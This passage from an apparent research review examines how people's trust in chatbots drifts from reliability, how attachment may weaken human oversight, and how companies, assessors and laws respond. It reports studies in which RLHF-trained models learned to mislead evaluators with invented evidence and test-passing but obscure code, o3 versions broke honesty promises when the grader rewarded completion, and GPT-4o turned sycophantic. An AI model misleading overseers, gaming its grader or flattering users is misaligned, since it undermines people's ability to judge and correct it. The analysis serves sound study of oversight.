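In the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, compliance was 63.0% among people who had to write a response to the warning before continuing. That was not significantly different from the control group or the group that could dismiss the warning, although the researchers had expected the written response to work best. They cite earlier work in which making people stop, a form of cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance when people made single decisions. But they also cite a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing failed. Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI less persuasive by slowing its replies, though they also shortened the replies.

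Another option is to have people answer before they see the AI's advice. This keeps the system's manner from influencing their first judgement, but in the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people then tended to stick to that judgement. Berger and colleagues instead propose that a person and an AI judge a case separately and, if the two disagree, a second person decides without having seen the AI's advice. Using existing judgements, they calculated that this method would be right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received advice directly.

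The gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than direct advice. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, while people who had already committed to the correct answer kept it 80% of the time. Cases that fool an AI often seem to fool people too. The method looks useful for a hospital that wants more correct diagnoses, but less suited to someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, though it stops a persuasive or likeable system from influencing the people who judge its answers.

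Training has mixed results. Puppart and Aru, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, found in an experiment that a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce overreliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. The evidence is better for inoculation, which teaches people about manipulative techniques before they meet them. In an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, inoculation improved people's discernment without making them distrust everything. A remedy should aim for this result, but most of this research concerns news and social media posts. When Poonsiriwong and colleagues briefed people on dark patterns before a live chat, the briefing did not significantly reduce compliance.

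### Why trust and reliability drift apart

Matching trust to reliability depends on feedback, and chatbot users get little of it. A pilot usually finds out if the autopilot has flown to the wrong place. Someone who asks a chatbot why the Hanseatic League declined may believe a wrong answer for the rest of her life. The feedback she does get is also biased. If she checks only the answers that look doubtful, she will catch those mistakes but miss the convincing ones, so it will seem to her that she can tell when the chatbot is wrong.

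People who check answers carefully can still be confident and wrong. One participant in a study by Villavicencio and colleagues reported verifying answers on the web and feeling very sure of the results, but got only half the questions right.

Experience with one system is also a poor guide to another. Models that sound much alike differ greatly in how often they guess instead of admitting that they don't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on questions it fails to answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The following month, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The settings differed somewhat, with the Claude and OpenAI models running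 at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 30, one guesses wrongly on 59% and the other on 4%, and they decline to answer the rest. The first gives about 18 wrong answers, so a fifth of all the answers it gives are wrong. The second gives about one, or under 2%. A user who moves from the second model to the first should become far more sceptical, but the answers may not differ in tone. *Technological folie à deux*, an article on chatbots and mental health, explains that people normally use a speaker's confidence to decide how much to believe, but a chatbot can express high confidence whether or not it is accurate.

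Checking also takes effort, and skipping it is often reasonable. Suppose looking something up takes three minutes and always finds the truth, while acting on a wrong answer wastes half an hour. Checking is worthwhile only if more than one answer in ten is wrong. That makes it worthwhile for the model that is wrong a fifth of the time, but not for the other. So as systems improve, sensible people will check less, and they will be more likely to miss the errors that remain. Help with checking is useful only if it takes little effort. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance only when using them to verify an answer was easier than doing the task unaided.

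Some users may not want the correction. In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) asked 173 Americans whether they would prefer ChatGPT to Google because it is humanlike, "despite incorrect or misleading information". On a five-point scale, people who used both every day averaged 3.5, and people who used only Google daily averaged 2.7. The daily users of both gave nearly the same answer when the reason given was ease of use or conversation. But an average of 3.5 is only mild agreement with a hypothetical statement, and people who are relaxed about errors in general might still object strongly to a particular wrong answer, such as one about their mortgage.

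Companies have reasons not to be open about their chatbots' limitations and error rates. Gulati and Oliver argue that such openness could reduce people's trust in chatbots, because users currently overestimate how competent they are. They suggest thinking of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson working for the company that runs it. Based on Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's evidence, that should be a more useful warning than "this is an AI", because it concerns motive.

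### Whether correction reaches the response

The argument's fifth premise, that the usual means of correcting trust do not affect how people respond to social cues, is too strong as a general claim. People resisted influence much better when they learned that a chatbot was trying to persuade or manipulate them, and a well-timed prompt helped even though they rarely noticed the manipulation themselves.

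People also learn from errors they can see. In Liu and colleagues' study, quiz participants became less inclined to follow Claude after it had argued for an answer they knew to be wrong. Several participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study said they checked answers because AI had misled them before, and others grew suspicious when a link didn't work. People can evidently handle AI advice well in some settings. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams who could consult two AIs took up a wrong answer in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right one, and missed correct help in 3.9%.

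The same quiz teams did worse when the errors were harder to see. If both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the rate at which teams abandoned a correct answer rose above 10%. If one AI backed a team's wrong answer, the team missed the other AI's correct advice 64.5% of the time. Seeing errors corrects people's trust mostly on subjects they already know well enough to notice them. Even a visible error may not be enough, at least under pressure, since the volunteers followed a robot through smoke after watching it go wrong.

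Familiarity alone doesn't seem to make people more cautious, though Heyselaar's account of desktop computers might have suggested that it would. In *CompanionSim*, frequent users of AI gave companion chatbots higher ratings for trust, likeability and human-likeness. Yazan and colleagues likewise found that daily users of ChatGPT trusted it more. People who trust a system are more likely to use it, so neither result shows that use increases trust. A trusting attitude also doesn't always go with careless monitoring. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a measure of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of automation failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

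The evidence supports only a narrower version of the premise. Labels that only identify a system as AI do little to reduce its influence. Stronger warnings can make people more resistant, but trials in live chats have not shown that they help people tell good advice from bad. In the experiment that came closest to testing an emotional response, a chatbot took people's side in their own quarrels. Warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not clearly reduce its influence on their judgement.

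The premise is largely untested for people attached to a chatbot. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, reports that participants came to treat their companions' judgements and advice as reliable. In the trials of warnings, people had known the chatbot for a few minutes and lost nothing by doubting it. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year would have much more to lose by believing the warning.

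## Oversight by people attached to the system

Affective capture is a state in which a person's attachment to a system makes them discount evidence against it that would persuade someone unattached. For example, they may disbelieve a warning because believing it would spoil the relationship. An overseer in this state could read an accurate report of a fault and still leave the system running.

### A test for affective capture

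An experiment based on this definition could have two people read the same report of a fault, for example that a companion gave wrong answers to 6 of 20 questions about combining medicines. One person has talked with the companion daily for a month, and the other has never used it. Each then says how much they would trust its medical answers and whether the company should disable those answers. If the regular user is more lenient, attachment may be the reason.

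Experience is another possible reason, because a long record can reasonably outweigh a short report. Suppose both people start out expecting 90% of the companion's medical answers to be right. The newcomer's expectation is a guess worth about 10 answers, while the regular user has checked 100 answers and found 90 of them correct. Adding the 20 answers in the report gives:

newcomer: (9 + 14) / (10 + 20) = 77%

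regular user: (90 + 14) / (100 + 20) = 87%

The regular user's trust falls much less, though neither person has made a mistake. Her record would be weak evidence if she had never checked the answers or if they had been about grammar.

To separate attachment from experience, researchers could randomly assign people to a month with a sociable or a reserved version of the same model, as Kirk and colleagues did, and make sure that both versions gave the same factual answers. Everyone would then have a similar record to go on when they read the report. The measure would be:

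capture = average fall in trust after the reserved version − average fall in trust after the sociable version

A positive result would mean that the sociable version had led people to discount the report. Some participants should read a false report instead, to test whether people still distinguish true reports from false ones. An overseer who dismisses both has stopped listening to criticism, but one who dismisses only the false ones is doing the job well, however fond she is of the chatbot.

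A user can therefore be fond of a system without being captured by it. A retired nurse might say goodnight to her companion every evening and still look up every dose it mentions. If a report of its errors lowers her trust as much as anyone else's, her attachment has not affected her judgement. A user can also dismiss such a report without being captured. The man who changed his mind about a congestion charge after checking a chatbot's figures might dismiss a report that it gets traffic figures wrong. That might be unwise, but he would be relying on his own checks, not acting out of fondness for the chatbot.

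The case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, is harder to classify. In autumn 2021 he began testing LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, for discriminatory or hateful speech. Over months of conversation he came to believe it was a person. Nitasha Tiku reported in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (The Washington Post, June 2022) that he had invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA. Google put him on leave, said the evidence did not support his claims, and dismissed him in July.

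Tiku talked to LaMDA too, and it told her that it did not think of itself as a person. Lemoine said this was because she had treated it like a robot, so it had told her what she wanted to hear. This looks like discounting, because the same explanation would undermine his own transcripts, in which he had treated LaMDA as a person and it had talked like one.

But Lemoine was also a priest, and he told the Post that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist. Someone with the same religious beliefs might have agreed with him after reading the transcripts, without ever talking to LaMDA. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the executives who dismissed his claim, had himself written that he increasingly felt he was "talking to something intelligent". So a strong social response to LaMDA did not determine what people concluded about it.

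The trial by Kirk and colleagues provides better evidence that long contact can change such beliefs. After a month, agreement that AI systems are really conscious and have feelings was about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale among people who had talked to relationship-seeking versions than among those who had talked to relationship-avoiding ones. A single session had no detectable effect. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious, and the researchers did not ask whether participants would defend it against criticism.

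### The nearest experiment

No published trial appears to have run the test for capture. In the closest one, *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew. Drew asked about their day, told them about its favourite food, and then made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, a correction came from either a web page, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or Drew itself.

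All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by similar amounts, 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the groups. In the two groups corrected by the web page or Dr. Kerry, how much people had disclosed to Drew was almost unrelated to how much their belief changed (correlations of −0.02 and −0.12). If attachment made people resist correction from outside, those who had disclosed most should have changed their minds least. But with only about 35 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

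Some people held Drew's friendliness against it. One participant felt that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie". This reaction is the opposite of capture, and it suggests that a charming system can lose more trust than a dull one when people discover a fault.

Sen and Lee recommend that chatbots correct their own mistakes. People rated the chatbot Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it did so, and at about 4.8 when the correction came from elsewhere. But the higher rating was not necessarily more accurate. One participant took the correction to mean that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", although the experimenters had scripted both the mistake and the correction. A chatbot that gracefully admits small mistakes could keep more trust than it deserves.

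Every participant had chatted with Drew, so the experiment had no unattached group, and 15 minutes is too short to form much of a relationship. The trial by Kirk and colleagues involved longer contact, but its results don't include a test of how people react to a fault. Combining the two designs would be fairly easy.

### Users who check answers

Most oversight of chatbots is informal. A user reads an answer, decides whether it sounds right and sometimes looks it up. Attachment could weaken this checking even without strong loyalty, because a person who turns to a companion for comfort may stop thinking to check its replies.

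*From Reliance to Overreliance* describes a man who repeatedly talked to a chatbot called Psychologist about stress and a girl he liked. He found its advice useful, said he would come back for more, and eventually asked it whether he should keep living as he had been. Another participant came to rely on an AI companion's advice about her relationship with her mother. These cases show people handing over decisions, but they don't show that the advice was bad or that a less attached person would have questioned it. There is also no reference source for checking advice on a question like whether to keep living as before.

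In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the subject of conversation affected people's reliance on the AI more than the model's manner did. They measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI, acted on its advice or used its information. Relationship-seeking versions raised the score by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, while talking about emotional matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6. The effect of the subject grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. A reserved chatbot that people consult about their marriages may therefore need more outside checking than a chatty one that they ask about tax policy.

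The obvious safeguard is review by people or programs outside the conversation. Outside reviewers have no relationship with the companion to protect, but they can't replace a careful user. Suppose a companion makes 100 errors and a careful user would catch 40. If she stops checking, a reviewer who reads a tenth of the conversations and spots half the errors in them will catch about 5. Review is useful because even five similar errors, about medicines for example, can reveal a fault that the company can then fix for everyone.

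Outside review also works better for some errors than for others. A pharmacist can see from a transcript that two drugs don't mix, but can't tell whether a companion is right when it tells a woman that her sister has always been jealous of her. The woman is the only person in the conversation who might know. For advice of this sort, another person who knows her is probably a better outside check, but heavy use of a companion may leave her with fewer such people. Outside review also intrudes on users' privacy, so companies would need their consent or a way to remove identifying details.

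### Users who rate answers

Companies train models on people's approval, so users also oversee future versions of a system whenever they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They may reward replies that are pleasing but wrong.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

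The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small number of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could have supported their impression. It released the update on the basis of the users' approval, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025), the company admitted that "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

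The episode doesn't show that attached users distorted the ratings. Even a first-time user can enjoy a flattering reply, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate the ratings of long-standing users from the rest. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up data. The people who noticed that something was wrong were experienced testers who had spent a lot of time with the models, so long contact can evidently improve an overseer's judgement as well as impair it.

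Training on approval can also make errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested small models before and after such training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and ten computing students had ten minutes to judge a program. They earned more for correct judgements. The training rewards came from a model that predicted how people judge arguments, a model that predicted public votes between chatbots, or, for programs, two simple tests like those people tend to write.

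| Task and source of reward | Rise in share of wrong outputs accepted (points) | Judgements that were mistaken, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 24.1 | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, public votes | 23.5 | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 18.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate. Instead, they learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that were hard to read but passed the tests evaluators tried. In the first experiment, evaluators' overall approval rose by only 6 points, far less than their approval of wrong answers, which suggests that they had become worse at judging answers and not just more willing to approve them.

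None of these evaluators had an emotional bond with the model, so approval is a flawed training signal even without one. The 2023 models were tiny by current standards, and the evaluators were short of time. Today's models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but the same pressure could affect how they behave on harder ones.

A model may also learn to aim at the grader's approval itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from two stages of a training run that had no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while company leaders prefer honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only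 by breaking a promise to be honest.

The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. The late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, so its honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. The grader was an automated program and most of the tasks involved coding, so the result applies to human raters only by analogy. If a model did come to track users' approval in this way, a forgiving user would hold it to a low standard.

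One remedy is to ask for ratings later. A week after a chatbot advises her on how to ask for a pay rise, a user knows whether the advice worked. Later ratings would also be less influenced by the early appeal of a sociable manner, which faded over the month in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. But attachment grew over the same month, so a late rating from a regular user replaces one source of bias with another. Asking specifically about helpfulness may help, since a sociable manner did not raise helpfulness ratings in that trial, and those ratings stayed stable.

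The other remedy is to use raters who have had no contact with the system. They have no relationship with it to protect, but they can still respond to warmth in a written reply, as people did when they preferred GPT-4's sympathy to that of crisis-line volunteers. The evaluators in the experiments by Wen and colleagues had no earlier contact with the system either, and persuasive wrong answers still fooled them. Such raters therefore also need time and a way to look things up. Providing these costs far more than collecting thumbs-up clicks, which is presumably why companies use the clicks.

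OpenAI's own remedies after the rollback were less drastic. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to its expert testers.

### Users who resist a correction

Users can also oversee AI collectively, by protesting a company's decisions. But if many of them are attached to a system, they may oppose the company's attempts to correct or withdraw it.

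On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and one student told the company's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the change. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Some posts did both.

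OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. One reason it gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026), though the share among paying users must have been higher. Users revolted again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). According to the Chinese news report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026), supporters were still campaigning in October and were now asking OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that they could keep it permanently. OpenAI is also due to remove the model from its service for software developers in January 2027, according to *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026).

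If people who had lost a faulty companion could run a released copy on their own machines, OpenAI could not correct it and no one could withdraw it, whatever was later discovered about its faults. The request for a release therefore matters more for oversight than a demand to keep the model in a menu.

GPT-4o had known faults. Besides the problems with the April update, it had endorsed the behaviour of someone who left rubbish hanging in a park, and OpenAI said that GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". But the protests don't show that its supporters were discounting such evidence. Some users had practical complaints, so *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) is too sweeping when it suggests reading the movement as grief over a lost attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". One user in Lai's sample said that losing GPT-4o without notice was a huge blow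 to a creative business, a reasonable complaint about a supplier. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning, but also an English-speaking user who found that the new version reasoned badly and contradicted itself.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the largest study, collected 61,846 posts over eight months and found a similar mixture. People wrote about relationships, but also about whether the replacement was good enough and whether OpenAI had treated them fairly. Neither this study nor Lai's shows what typical users thought, because posts on a campaign's hashtag come from the people who care most, and Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts.

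The movement led OpenAI to reverse its August decision. OpenAI also says that the feedback "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm. People who were fond of one model therefore helped shape the personality of its successors. They may have passed on some of its sycophancy if that was what they were responding to, or benefited everyone if they were responding to its tact and imagination.

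### Grief after an update

Losing an AI companion to an update can hurt even when the update is justified. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors, and the share of negative posts on its forum rose from 13% to 38%. After the launch of GPT-5, the share of negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20% to 33%.

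Some of this was probably ordinary annoyance at a worse product, but more users also posted about loss, saying that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among these posts about loss, about 20% of those on Replika and 15% of those on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas notes that the study captured people's language, not clinical diagnoses, and that Reddit users may differ from other users.

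People can grieve over a correction to an AI system and still judge fairly whether it was needed, just as a man can accept that a vet was right to put down his dog and still miss the dog badly. But grief still makes correction harder, because a company that expects thousands of distressed customers may put off fixing a fault.

The responsibility that some users feel for a companion could also make it harder to correct. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, quote a Replika user who knew that his companion was a program but was afraid to delete his account in case the companion ceased to exist. They list a tendency to arouse protectiveness among the traits that could make companions harmful, though they state that their account of its effects is speculative. Someone who feels this way might oppose a shutdown for the companion's sake, even if he accepted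 all the evidence against it. This obstacle would be different from capture, and better evidence about the fault would not remove it.

### Changing a system gradually

Companies could reduce both grief and resistance by announcing changes early and making them in stages. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no companion platform had deliberately designed how a relationship should end. A user's summary of a paper on the subject, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, lists proposals including advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode" and a readable copy of past chats. Knox and colleagues mention a 1990s precedent, the pocket-sized digital pets called Tamagotchis. Some died if their owners neglected them, but others grew up, found a partner and left.

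The case for gradual change is plausible but largely untested. Lai found that posts describing the August removal as a loss of choice were more likely to demand rights for users. This suggests that the way OpenAI made the change caused some of the anger, though it is only an association in what people chose to write. People also protested the February retirement, even though it came with notice and a warmer replacement, and notice gives a campaign time to organise.

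A company that retires an old model to save money can stage the change over months, but one that finds its AI companion encouraging suicide has to act much faster. OpenAI was right to begin withdrawing the April update within days. When a fault is less urgent, a company may be able to correct it without changing the rest of the system's personality, so that users don't experience the repair as a death.

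Secrecy makes the problem worse. In September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Wu describes this as part of the dispute over GPT-4o. The switch was a safety measure, but users who notice a sudden change of tone and get no explanation have some reason to distrust the company. OpenAI also had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5, which was unlikely to persuade users that they were losing only a piece of software.

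### Professional overseers

Professional evaluators of AI systems have better tools than ordinary users, and they can work from logs and experiments without chatting to the system. Some now work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

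Bank examiners who work beside a bank's staff for years risk becoming sympathetic to its point of view. American regulators therefore usually move the lead examiner of a large bank to another post after about five years. Rotating AI assessors between companies could help for the same reason, but a new assessor has to learn how the company works and may miss problems that her predecessor would have recognised.

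Rotation is a weaker remedy for attachment to the system. An assessor who moves from a post at Anthropic to one at OpenAI leaves her Anthropic colleagues behind, but she can still use Claude every evening. A five-year rotation would also be far too long if attachment can begin within a month. More frequent moves would waste the kind of familiarity that let OpenAI's testers sense a problem in April 2025.

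An easier precaution would be to apply the test for capture to the assessors' own work. When an assessor judges a fault minor, a colleague who has never worked with that model could read the same evidence and give a separate verdict. One disagreement would prove little, but if the assessors closest to a model were regularly more lenient about it than their colleagues, their employer would have reason to step in. The comparison would also catch leniency caused by friendship with the company's staff.

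There is no evidence so far that professional assessors suffer from affective capture. Close work with a company can still produce unwelcome findings, as the joint research by Apollo Research and OpenAI on o3's sensitivity to its grader did. Lemoine is the best-known tester to take up a system's cause, and the other people at Google who examined his claims were able to reject them. A single attached overseer is much less dangerous when someone else has the authority to disagree.

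### What the law leaves to users

Laws on AI companions mostly rely on telling users that they are dealing with an AI. New York's law, in force since November 2025, and California's SB 243, since January 2026, require notices that the companion is not human. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and also bans some kinds of manipulation. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like AI services that went further than any of these laws.

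| Provision | Does it depend on the user's judgement? |
|---|---|
| California: notice that a companion is AI, if a reasonable person could think it human | Yes |
| California: for users known to be minors, a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is AI, with a suggestion to take a break | Yes |
| New York: notice at the start of use and at least every three hours during continued use | Yes |
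| California and New York: a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts | No |
| EU: notice that the user is dealing with an AI system | Yes |
| EU: ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | No |
| China (draft): reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use | Yes |
| China (draft): ban on obstructing users who want to leave | No, once they decide to leave |
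| China (draft): advance notice before a provider withdraws a feature | No |

The provisions in the "yes" rows work only if the user takes the notice seriously, and there is little evidence that attached users do. The rules on suicidal users place the duty on the company, so they can protect even a user who trusts her companion completely.

Enforcement can make a law depend on the user's judgement again. California lets people harmed by a violation sue the company, but a user who is devoted to a companion may be the least likely to think it has harmed her. In New York, the attorney general enforces the law, which avoids this problem. Public authorities also enforce the European ban, but they would have to show that a technique distorted people's decisions and that significant harm was at least likely. A companion that pleads with users to stay another minute would probably not meet that standard.

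The Chinese draft is unusual in addressing attachment directly. It told providers not to design products to replace human contact or induce dependence, and to remind users who show signs of excessive dependence that they are talking to an AI. To detect those signs, a company has to monitor its users' emotional state, which is a considerable intrusion, and it could use the information to make the product more compelling.

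Only the European Act addresses the weaknesses of overseers. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output. The clause covers overreliance in general and doesn't mention fondness for the system. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including this one, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

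### The charge of paternalism

Many attached users would object to all this on principle. Adults choose their own friends, take bad advice from them and stay loyal to them against the evidence, and no regulator asks to review the conversations. One user whom Lai quotes compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". OpenAI has promised a version of ChatGPT for adults based on "treating adults like adults". The objection is stronger because nobody has shown that attached users are worse at judging faults than other people.

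Pataranutaporn and Mahari, in *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, reply that consent to a relationship with an AI may be illusory. They point to the imbalance between a lonely person and a system that draws on the charm of all human culture, and ask whether people can meaningfully consent when "for many the alternative is nothing at all". But having few alternatives doesn't usually make a choice invalid. A man who takes the only job in town has still agreed to take it. The argument is stronger against a company that hides what its product does, because then the user has not agreed to what harms him.

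Most of these safeguards don't require anyone to think attached users are incompetent. A judge doesn't hear her own son's case, however fair she is, because other people depend on the verdict. An attached user's ratings can also affect other people, since hundreds of millions may use the same model, and a company can give those ratings less weight without interfering in her conversations. She is also free to ignore the findings of an outside review. When a fault in her AI companion could hurt only her and she has understood it, the case for taking the companion away is weak, and the company should warn her and let her decide. The case is much stronger when the companion also talks to children or is telling her to stop taking her medicine.

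Users also have knowledge that outsiders lack. Wu argues that companies should treat users' experience as evidence about what a change does after release. A woman who has used a model every day for a year may well be the first to notice that an update has made it worse. Her report therefore deserves a hearing, but she should not decide alone whether to keep the model.
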